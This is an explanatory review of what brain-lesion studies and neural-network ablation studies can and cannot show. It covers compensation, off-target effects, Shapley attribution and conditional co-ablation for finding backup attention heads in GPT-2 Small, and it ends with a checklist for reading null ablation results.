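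The result for long and short trials rests on two monkeys and on trials in which the laser reduced activity by at least a quarter. The statistical evidence that duration mattered was marginal for the monkeys' choices but stronger for their confidence, which the researchers measured by how often a monkey chose a small guaranteed reward over the chance of a large one.

### Lesions that ordinary tests miss

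A region can also seem unimportant because the experiment never tests the animal in a situation where the region matters. Murphy, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *Contrasting effects of selective lesions of nucleus accumbens core or shell*, trained 36 rats to wait for a brief light and then poke their noses into the hole where it had appeared. Poking too early counted as impulsive. The nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain, has an inner core and an outer shell. Twelve rats received toxin lesions to the core, twelve to the shell, and twelve had the same surgery without the toxin. The researchers later examined the brains and kept the results from the eight core and nine shell lesions that had hit only their targets.

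The rats with core lesions missed more trials than the others during the first four days of testing, but neither lesion caused a lasting deficit. Both lesioned groups performed as well as the controls when the researchers shortened the light, lengthened the wait, or reversed the rule so that a rat earned food only by not responding. If anything, the rats with shell lesions responded slightly faster on the harder versions.

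More than 60 days after surgery, the researchers gave the rats amphetamine, which made the control rats respond too early. At the higher of two doses, the rats with core lesions made more premature responses than the controls and those with shell lesions made fewer, although both lesions had seemed almost harmless before the drug.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that other tissue had compensated for the lesions and hidden their effects. The core group's early misses support this, but the shell group had no early deficit to recover from. They also accept that the two parts may instead do little in a well-practised task, and matter for impulsive behaviour mainly when amphetamine raises the activity of dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal. The amphetamine test shows that the lesions changed the brain, but not that the missing tissue had contributed to the ordinary task.

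An unexpected event can expose a deficit that routine tests miss. Lopes and colleagues had rats with and without motor cortex lesions cross an obstacle course. On repeated trials, the lesions caused no impairment in many measures of movement and learning. But when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed under the rats, those with lesions coped clearly worse. The researchers propose that the motor cortex makes movement more robust when a situation demands a quick and unfamiliar response. Testing an ablated language model only on sentences from a few templates could also miss a deficit, because a component may matter only for text unlike the templates.

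Normal behaviour can also return while the brain still works differently. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a brain region that zebra finches need for singing. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for about two months and then recovered, although neuronal activity had only partly returned to normal.

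### Damage at a distance

In the early twentieth century, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term *diaschisis* for loss of function in regions far from a lesion but connected to it. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues, 2025) describes an example, patient SM. A car accident at the age of 18 left him unable to recognise many objects and faces. He could name only 61% of ordinary pictures of objects, compared with an average of 97% for people without brain damage. His difficulty was so severe that researchers at first expected damage on both sides of his brain, but a scan found one lesion of about one cubic centimetre on the right.

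The matching region on the left looked intact and responded normally when SM merely looked at objects, compared with a blank screen with a cross, but it responded abnormally when he had to tell objects apart. Parts of the visual system further up on both sides of the brain also responded weakly. Attributing the whole deficit to the missing cubic centimetre would therefore overestimate what that tissue does by itself. However, SM is a single patient, and researchers scanned him years after the accident, so nobody can tell how the left side of his brain worked before it.

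Animal experiments can compare the same behaviour with and without a lesion. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) did this for two skills that animals keep after a permanent lesion. In one experiment, rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each with its own precise technique. Earlier work had shown that rats can still do this after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance collapsed, although the drug reached a far smaller volume than the earlier lesions had destroyed. They later removed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as before.

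The second skill was the courtship song of the zebra finch. A small region called Nif sends input to HVC, which controls the song's timing. After muscimol injections into Nif on both sides, five birds produced shapeless sounds like the babbling of young birds just starting to learn. Yet birds with permanent lesions to Nif sang almost normally when they started singing again two days after surgery. They couldn't have relearned the song by practising, because they hadn't sung in between.

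Otchy and colleagues therefore suspected that losing Nif temporarily disrupts HVC. They recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side, and in four birds they removed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's resting activity immediately fell sharply, then recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after little more than an hour, and some of their first songs were badly distorted. Their songs were back to normal by the second day. The pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third day, apart from the drift usual in such recordings. HVC's activity had changed more in birds that lost more of Nif.

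A simple simulation shows how HVC could recover without practice. HVC works like a chain of neurons in which each group sets off the next, and input from Nif helps each group reach its firing threshold. Without Nif, many neurons fall short, so the chain runs slowly or stops before the end. If every neuron gradually becomes easier to trigger until its usual level of activity returns, the chain runs normally again. The simulation predicted that songs would slow down and end early just after the lesion, and the researchers found both effects in the birds. However, they can't rule out other mechanisms.

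Otchy and colleagues call a region's role *permissive* if a behaviour currently needs the region's activity but not information from it. The role is *instructive* if the region supplies information or computation that the system can't get elsewhere. Nif's role in adult song seems to be permissive. The evidence that the motor cortex plays a permissive role in lever pressing is weaker, because the researchers didn't record from the regions that carry out the presses. Both regions could still be instructive for other behaviour. For example, rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever presses.

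### What lesion inference assumes

The traditional standard of evidence in lesion research is the double dissociation. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, say a dissociation occurs when a lesion impairs one function but not another. If a lesion elsewhere does the reverse, the two results form a double dissociation. This rules out some simple explanations, such as one task being harder than the other. For example, difficulty alone can't explain why patients with one lesion fail at recognising faces but not at naming tools if patients with another lesion show the reverse.

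But every double dissociation includes two null results, and compensation can produce both. Suppose regions P and Q both normally contribute to functions A and B. If P is lost, Q can handle B alone but not A. If Q is lost, P can handle A alone but not B. Lesions will then produce a perfect double dissociation, and a researcher may conclude that P is for A and Q is for B. The lesions correctly show which region each function requires, but they don't show that both regions normally contribute to both functions.

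Another problem is that the effects of damage may spread. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, points out that researchers usually assume the undamaged parts of the mind go on working as they did before. She calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is probably wrong in general. It makes sense if the mind consists of modules that each work on limited information without influence from the others. She proposes instead that processing is graded, distributed and interactive, so damage in one place changes what happens in others.

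She applies this to three selective impairments, which affect knowledge of living things, the ability to shift visual attention away from something, and conscious recognition of faces. If most knowledge about animals concerns how they look, and this visual knowledge helps people retrieve everything else they know about animals, then losing it would impair all knowledge of animals. A patient could then know much less about animals than about tools, and seem to have lost a part of the mind that stores facts about living things, even though no part was reserved for them. For all three impairments, Farah argues that dropping the locality assumption leads to a more plausible account of the normal mind.

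Researchers have disagreed about what violating locality means. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, questioned how Farah's own computer models violate it. The definition also matters for artificial networks. After an ablation, each remaining component of a transformer follows the same rule as before, because its weights haven't changed, but its output can change because its input has. Locality therefore always holds in an ablated network if "working as before" means following the same rule, but self-repair is one way of violating it if the phrase means producing the same output. A researcher who treats a head's total effect as its direct effect assumes that locality holds for outputs.

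Lesions can mislead even when nothing compensates for the damage. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of early computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation can reproduce the state of all 3,510 transistors. The researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

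Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect on whether they started. Removing any of the remaining 385 or so stopped only one or two of the games. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits. One game may need an operation that the others don't use, but the operation isn't specific to that game.

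In this case, the removals correctly show which transistors each game needs to start, but they don't explain how the chip works. This is partly because of the choice of test. Starting a game uses many operations at once, and the test can't detect damage that appears only later in the game. Jonas and Kording say the lesions might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. The indirect object task is closer to a single operation, but Wang and colleagues still needed more than ablations to establish that name movers copy names.

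### What temporary and permanent methods can settle

People who defend lesion research generally accept that no single method is enough. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in Otchy and colleagues' study, says in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that researchers could already have suspected such effects at a distance but that nobody had shown them so explicitly. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, says he wasn't surprised that temporary and permanent methods gave different results. The brain works on several time scales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of what a region does.

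Bell and Bultitude argue that patient studies are still among the most valuable ways of learning about the brain, and that animal experiments make up for many of the weaknesses of patient studies. Strokes follow the blood vessels rather than the borders between brain regions, and researchers usually test patients days, weeks or years later, when the brain may have reorganised. In animals, researchers can choose the place and time of a lesion and test the animal repeatedly.

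They also need to know exactly what their method removes. Surgeons who cut or suck out tissue often damage nerve fibres that pass through it, while some toxins kill the local neurons but spare those fibres. Bell and Bultitude give an example from humans in which two methods had opposite effects. Patients with lesions in the frontal eye fields, which help control where people look, were worse at suppressing eye movements, but people became better at it when researchers briefly disrupted the same regions with magnetic pulses.

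The size of the inactivated area also matters. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, explains that silencing tissue beyond the target area can exaggerate the area's importance, while leaving part of the target active can preserve some of the behaviour.

Comparing temporary and permanent methods can narrow the possibilities. The table covers cases where the animal doesn't practise the task between the permanent lesion and the test.

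| Temporary inactivation | Permanent lesion | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | Deficit | The region supplies something essential, or losing it permanently disrupts other regions |
| Deficit | No deficit | Other regions needed its activity only until they had adjusted, or they took over its work without practice |
| No deficit | No deficit | The task doesn't need the region, or other regions compensate before the test can detect a deficit |
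| No deficit | Deficit | The temporary method silenced too little, or the lesion damaged more than the region |

Each row still has two explanations. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* similarly notes that recovery after a lesion can mean either that the region was never directly involved or that another region compensated. Withholding practice rules out relearning the task, but another region could still have taken over without practice.

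In the finches, HVC's activity returned to its old pattern without Nif, so Nif can't have been the only source of that pattern. For LIP, compensation is the better explanation of the fading bias, because the recovery was specific to the task the monkeys had been doing. At the end of sessions, with LIP still silent, two of the monkeys strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side to one on the affected side. If later regions had simply returned to normal after the sudden loss of input, as HVC did, this preference should have faded too.

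The LIP and MT experiments also show how to make a null result more convincing. Researchers should confirm that they silenced most of the relevant neurons, analyze the first trials separately, and vary how long the animal has to respond. If they still find no effect, compensation is a less likely explanation, though they can't rule out compensation within the first few hundred milliseconds.

### How far the comparison with networks holds

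An ablated network can't learn to do without the missing component, because its weights stay fixed. Any compensation has to happen as the model processes the prompt. If a researcher runs 500 prompts through a model with one head removed, the last prompt gives exactly the result it would have given as the first, so nothing like the gradual fading of the LIP bias can occur across prompts. When a model generates a long text, it runs many times, and later runs can use what earlier ones computed. The effects of an ablation can therefore grow or shrink over the course of the text, but they don't carry over to a new prompt.

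Self-repair therefore resembles the compensation within single trials in MT more than the slower recovery in LIP. In self-repair and in MT, the rest of the system makes up for a missing signal while it is still producing its answer. Researchers have traced part of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small to particular attention heads, but nobody knows how the monkeys' brains compensated, so the mechanisms can't be compared.

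Off-target effects do occur in artificial networks too. Zeroing a component resembles silencing Nif, because it deprives later components of a steady input as well as information. Mean ablation preserves the steady input. If zeroing a component's output does a lot of harm and replacing it with its mean does little, the component's role for those prompts was mostly permissive, in Otchy and colleagues' sense. This may be common, since Li and Janson traced most of the harm from the usual ablations on the indirect object task to the replacement value.

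An artificial network also has no equivalent of the hours in which HVC recovered. The final normalisation step immediately rescales the residual stream, but it can't restore the pattern of activity that later components normally receive. Off-target effects therefore last as long as the ablation does, so even a permanent ablation resembles a temporary inactivation in this respect. Waiting before the test helped distinguish Nif's permissive role from an instructive one, but it doesn't help in a network.

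Retraining a damaged network is the counterpart of recovery from a brain lesion. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with VGG-19, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They removed a quarter of the filters, which are units that each detect one pattern across the whole image, from one of the two layers where removals did the most damage. They froze the layers above the damage and trained the network further on the original photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses.

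After one pass through the training photographs, accuracy was within one percentage point of its original level, and more training added little. The researchers then repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone. The network still recovered to within four points of its original accuracy, though recovery became slightly less complete as the damage increased.

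The intact network clearly relied on some of its filters, because before retraining, the accuracy lost by removing a quarter of them varied by up to 30 points depending on which were removed. Retraining showed only that the remaining filters could learn to make up for the loss, not that four fifths of the filters had been redundant. A single pass of retraining also covers 1.2 million labelled photographs. The equivalent in an animal experiment would be intensive rehabilitation on the task that the lesion had impaired.

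To imitate the finches' recovery instead, a researcher could adjust only the neurons' thresholds until each neuron returned to its usual average activity, without using any information about which answers are right. If performance recovered, the ablation had mainly disturbed the level of activity in later layers. If it recovered only after training on the task, the network probably had to replace lost information or computation. Meyes and colleagues trained the network on labelled photographs throughout, so their results can't distinguish between these two cases.

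Networks are easier to experiment on than brains. Researchers can run the same prompt with and without a component, knowing that nothing else differs, and can repeat the comparison as often as they like. Otchy and colleagues could inactivate and later remove the motor cortex in the same rat, but they couldn't put it back. Jeurissen and colleagues could only list the areas that might have compensated for LIP. In a network, researchers can record every activation and hold any of them fixed, so they can measure the direct effect and identify which components compensated. Both are very hard to do in a living brain.

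Even with full access to a system, though, the results of removing parts can still be hard to interpret. Jonas and Kording could cleanly remove each transistor in their microprocessor and observe the voltage on every wire, but they still learned little from single removals about what the transistors do.

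## Whether other ablation designs find the hidden components

Removing several components together, or removing one and then testing the rest again, finds components that single ablations miss, such as two that cover for each other. For example, ablating GPT-2 Small's heads one by one ranks its known backup heads barely better than chance. Repeating the ablations after removing the name mover heads, and ranking the remaining heads by how much their effect has grown, places the backups above most other heads. The main obstacle to these designs is the number of possible combinations of components.

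### Two units joined by OR

In the OR arrangement, the output is 1 if unit A or unit B works, so ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both lowers it by 1. The joint ablation reveals the whole effect but doesn't show how to divide it between the two units.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group earns together, is one way to divide it. Imagine adding the units one at a time to an empty network and crediting each with the improvement it brings. If A comes first, it gets 1 and B gets nothing. If B comes first, the credit is reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each unit one half. In general, the value of unit i among n units is

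φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of units added before i, and v(S) is the network's performance with only the units in S working. If the empty network scores zero, the values add up to the performance of the intact network. The effects of single ablations often don't. They add up to 0 for the OR pair, and to 2 if the output needs both units.

The table compares the OR pair with three other arrangements. Its last column gives the effect of removing B once A is gone, minus the effect of removing B while A still works.

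| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley values of A and B | Growth in B's effect once A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | +1 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| A works, B stands by | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | +1 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, so they show that B matters but not how. Kadem and Zheng conclude that when components depend on each other like this, importance emerges from their interactions rather than belonging to any one of them. The growth in B's effect distinguishes redundancy from joint necessity and from simple addition. But the OR pair and the standby pair agree in every column, so a researcher can't tell them apart just by removing units and measuring the output. The researcher also has to look at what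 B contributes while A is working. A dormant backup contributes nothing during that time, although its Shapley value is one half.

### Shapley values in neuroscience and their cost

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced this approach to lesion research in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. An exact calculation requires measuring the network's performance under all 2ⁿ combinations of lesions to its n elements.

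Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to eight pairs of neurons that help a worm find food by taste and smell. Eight pairs make 256 combinations, but earlier experiments, which destroyed neurons with a laser, covered only 31. They trained a statistical model on those 31 results to predict the rest. On experiments left out of its training, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical that attracted the worms. One pair contributed most for all four chemicals, while another had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms would do better without it. These values depend mostly on predicted results, although some prediction errors should cancel out in the averaging.

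In an artificial network, researchers can run the missing experiments and save time by sampling the orders at random. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used 1,000 orders per element on a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one neuron hardly changed the score, but that neuron had the highest Shapley value in the network, and cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Presumably the neuron's output does harm without this connection, and removing the whole neuron removes the harmful output too.

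*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* simulated lesions in which the brain regions contributing to a function were chosen in advance, then tested how well several methods identified those regions. Shapley analysis and another method that considers many regions together were considerably more accurate than methods that consider one region at a time. The single-region methods credited several regions that had no role, even when only one region mattered.

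How much single removals miss can depend on the task. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, studied a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. Single removals missed at least a third of the genes that contributed significantly to growth, but the genes they found accounted for up to 96% of the total contribution. For some narrower tasks, such as making one substance the cell needs, single removals found only 20% of the contributing genes, which accounted for 40% of the total. The researchers suggest that growth looks simpler because it requires all of these substances at once, which makes many genes essential. Similarly, how redundant a language model appears could depend on whether overall accuracy or performance on one narrow task is measured.

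GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which can be ablated in 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Sampling 1,000 orders in which to remove the heads would take about 144,000 ablation tests, compared with 144 for single ablations. That is feasible for a small model, though 1,000 orders might not be enough for so many heads. More seriously, the average head would be tested with about 70 others missing, so the results would describe a badly damaged model more than the one a researcher wants to explain.

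### Networks trained to sort

A researcher who wants to test only a few groups needs a way to choose them. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, chose them by comparing two measures of a component's importance. One was the accuracy lost when mean ablation removed the component, and the other was the size of its gradient, which indicates how strongly small changes to its weights would affect the error. Ye trained ten transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four MLP layers, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists.

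Ye called components "bloats" if their gradients ranked much higher than their ablation effects. Removing these components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8 points.

The joint loss was 14 times the average single loss. Ye describes it as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but the comparison should be with the sum of the single losses, since even four components with purely additive effects would give a ratio of four. Between three and four heads per network met the criterion on average. If the joint ablations removed that many, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the actual drop was about four times as large.

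The networks also varied widely, with two losing all their accuracy in the joint ablation and another losing only 10 points. In one network, removing single components lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14. That is less than twice the average single loss, so there is no sign that the components in that network compensated for each other. Ye didn't report removing random groups of the same size, and in a network of 20 components, general damage could account for part of the loss.

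The joint ablation suggests that the gradients were partly right to rank these components highly, and that single ablations had underrated them. The study instead presents its results as a failure of gradients, because the components seem dispensable. Strong disagreement between two measures of importance about several components is a good reason to remove those components together.

### Conditional co-ablation

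*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from components already known to matter and looks for others that become important without them. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method then takes four steps:

1. Remove u from the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Put u back, remove all of S, and record the logits as a new baseline.
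3. Remove u as well, and record how the logits change from that baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

A high score means that removing u has a larger effect once S is gone. To measure the size of a change, Gong and colleagues calculate its variance over the vocabulary:

E = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the intact model's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The score is the average of E over the prompts. E is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, as it should be, because such a change doesn't alter the model's predictions. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. GPT-2 Small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so the method needs 284 runs through the set of prompts, which take about six seconds for 48 prompts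 on one graphics processor.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to identify from measurements of single units in the intact network. Let q be 1 when the primary set works and 0 when it is missing. Let a backup b and an irrelevant unit n both have an activity of 1, and let the output be

q + (1 − q)b

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Removing b or changing it slightly has no effect, so its ablation effect and gradient are both zero. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. The two units also have the same activity, so any score calculated from these three measures must be the same for both. When q is 0, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

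The proof doesn't cover measures based on the weights or on comparisons between units. It also concerns a perfectly dormant backup, whereas GPT-2 Small's backups together add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and 1.68 after the name movers are removed.

### How well it recovers the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

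| Method | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model's two states. The same gradient method reached 0.938 when the researchers took the difference between its values before and after removing the name movers. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength followed that of the name movers, which requires only the intact model, gave an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the ranking compares heads with each other, but it means real backups can leave evidence in an intact network.

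The ranking is also less useful in practice than an AUC of 0.941 suggests, because about eight of the 133 other heads rank above an average backup. Only four of the eight known backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20, but the ratio becomes unstable when a head's effect in the intact model is close to zero.

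The ranking depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these groups instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Comparable damage alone therefore doesn't make the backups important. Removing only some of the name movers still worked well, with an AUC of 0.94 for one and 0.97 for two. Removing irrelevant heads along with all three name movers lowered the AUC, down to 0.74 with four extra heads.

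To test whether the selected heads cause the recovery, the researchers removed the name movers and held other heads at their intact-model outputs. Holding the eight known backups fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and doing the same with the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90. This is evidence that the selected heads help cause the recovery, but a larger drop doesn't mean a better list of backups. The eight heads chosen by the best intact-model gradient method included none of the known backups, yet holding them fixed lowered the logit difference by 1.36.

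### Completing a circuit and testing other models

Gong and colleagues also ran a version of the completeness test in which they removed the name movers. They define incompleteness as the difference between how far the logit difference falls in the circuit and how far it falls in the whole model. Incompleteness was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, and 0.24 after they added the eight heads that the method ranked highest. Adding random heads instead gave 0.50. The new circuit was also more complete than the one Wang and colleagues had documented, which scored 0.30.

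The lowest incompleteness, 0.18, came from adding the heads that had the largest effects after the name movers were removed, even if those effects were no larger than before. Only one of these heads was a known backup, so a circuit can reproduce the model's response to an ablation using heads other than the ones that normally compensate.

The researchers also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on copying from repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed four induction heads from each model and used the method to choose ten more heads. In all eight models, removing those ten as well did more damage than removing ten random heads, on average 6.70 times as much. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a ratio of 22, raised this average a lot.

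This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because nobody has listed the backups in these models, so the selected heads might matter for copying without being backups. Choosing heads by single ablation gave a higher ratio than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models, and the gradient method from the GPT-2 test had a slightly higher average ratio, at 6.86. So although conditional co-ablation was better at finding GPT-2's backups, it wasn't clearly better at finding heads whose removal does damage in these models.

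In another test, the researchers compared each head's score with how much recovery was lost when they held that head fixed. They used three kinds of prompt for each of four primary sets, including induction heads and S-inhibition heads. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The score is useful for deciding which heads to test next but is a poor measure of how much repair each head performs.

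### Why the knockout cost 5% in one study and 11% in another

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11% (0.28 of 2.57), compared with 5% in Wang and colleagues' study. The newer paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the two experiments used different prompts and replacement values.

Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, while Gong and colleagues used one. The prompts must account for part of the difference between the studies, because the logit difference was 3.56 in one and 2.57 in the other before anyone removed a head. The same loss in logits is a larger percentage of the smaller value. But this explains only a little of the gap, since a 5% loss from 3.56 is about 0.18 logits, which is only 7% of 2.57.

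The choice of replacement value could explain much of the rest. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation preserved the information that a name should come next, while Gong and colleagues' zero ablation removed that information as well. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because they found its results noisy.

This explanation is an inference from the two procedures. Running both kinds of ablation on both sets of prompts would test it. Both figures are small, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the case for testing backups.

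### Cheaper precautions

Avoiding zero ablation takes almost no extra effort. When Gong and colleagues switched from zero to mean ablation, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.75 for ordinary single ablations and from 0.94 to 0.97 for conditional co-ablation, a more complicated design. The switch narrowed the gap between the two designs, but single ablations still missed much of what conditional co-ablation found.

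Freezing normalisation at its values from the intact run is also easy. In GPT-2 Small, this raised the AUC of conditional co-ablation from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, while the effects of other heads shrank on average, so normalisation had been adding noise to the ranking rather than creating the backups' response.

Path patching let Wang and colleagues find the name mover heads despite the backup heads. But it can't find a backup head that contributes nothing in the intact model unless the researcher repeats the patching after removing the primary heads.

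Attribution patching, or AtP, can screen many components quickly because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one instead of patching them one by one. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons why this can miss important components. One is that gradients are a poor guide when a head's attention is saturated, meaning that a small change hardly affects where the head attends but a large one would. The paper's improved method therefore recalculates the attention weights before using gradients for the later steps.

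The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.9. The gradient adds the two effects together, so the head's estimated effect is only 0.1. The improved method repeats the gradient calculation with one layer's contribution left out each time, a form of dropout applied only to the gradients. When it leaves out the opposing layer, the head's estimated effect rises to 1.0. This helps find components whose effects are cancelled by later layers, but it can't activate a dormant backup. This was the gradient method that scored 0.665 on the intact model in the GPT-2 test.

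The simplest form of joint ablation removes one component at a time and tests the remaining ones again after each removal. Mueller suggests this greedy search as a reasonable compromise, since nobody can test every combination. Choosing ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads this way takes 1,395 tests. The search may start badly if the most important heads have good backups, because removing any one of them has little effect in the first round. But once the search has removed one head from a redundant pair, the next round can detect the effect of removing the other.

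Removing random groups of components can reveal some of what an ordered search misses. *AtP* recommends patching random subsets of the components that seemed unimportant, to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be. The same idea applies to redundancy. If each remaining component has an even chance of being removed, a given pair is removed together in a quarter of the groups, and the chance that 20 groups all miss it is 0.3%. But a set of eleven components that can all substitute for each other would be removed in full in only one group out of 2,048. Removing half of the remaining components may also break the task for unrelated reasons, so large random groups are most informative when removing them does little damage.

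### How far a search can go

The next table shows how quickly the number of combinations grows for GPT-2 Small. The times assume that every test runs as fast as those in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where 144 single ablations on 48 prompts took 2.9 seconds.

| Heads removed together | Number of groups | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
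| 4 | 17 million | 4 days |
| 11 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 6 million years |

Researchers should test all pairs of heads in a model this small. But the three name movers and eight backups make a group of eleven, and there are too many possible groups of that size to test them all. Larger models have more heads and take longer per test, and searching neurons instead of heads would add many more combinations. Deutscher and colleagues faced the same problem in their yeast model. As they removed larger groups of genes, the number of fatal combinations grew, but these made up a smaller share of all possible combinations, so random sampling became less likely to find them.

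Conditional co-ablation avoids an exhaustive search only when the primary set is already known. A researcher who has found no important component doesn't know what to remove first. Using each head in turn as the primary set would find redundant pairs with no more tests than removing every pair, but it would miss a backup that responds only when two or more heads are missing.

Even the well-studied GPT-2 circuit has compensation that the list of backups doesn't cover. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11 logits, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17. Those 133 include the counterweights 10.7 and 11.10. A search for heads whose effect grows would tend to overlook these two, because removing them matters less after the name movers are gone.

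Removing all eleven heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). Random groups of the same size showed no such excess, so the result is strong evidence of redundancy. But 1.27 of the original 2.57 logits remained, so other heads or MLP layers must still have been favouring the right name. The experiment doesn't show which ones already did so before the eleven were removed.

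### How to read a null result

When removing a component changes little, a researcher can work through these steps before concluding that it is unimportant:

1. Repeat the ablation with mean or resampled values and with normalisation frozen. Use varied prompts, and look at individual prompts as well as the average.
2. Measure the component's direct effect. If it is large, later changes are offsetting the loss.
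3. Find the later components whose contributions changed, and hold them at their intact values while repeating the ablation. If the output now falls further, their response was hiding part of the effect.
4. Remove each of those later components alone, then together with the original one. An improvement from removing it alone points to a counterweight, and a joint loss greater than the sum of the single losses points to a backup.
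5. If the direct effect is small too, the component may work through others or be a backup itself. Patch its routes to later components, and test it again after removing components that do a similar job or are active at the same times.
6. Compare every joint ablation with random groups of the same size, to separate redundancy from general damage.
7. Report the result with its conditions: the replacement value, the prompts, the groups tested and the smallest effect that the experiment could have detected. If no joint ablation was run, say only that the intact model can do without the component on those prompts.
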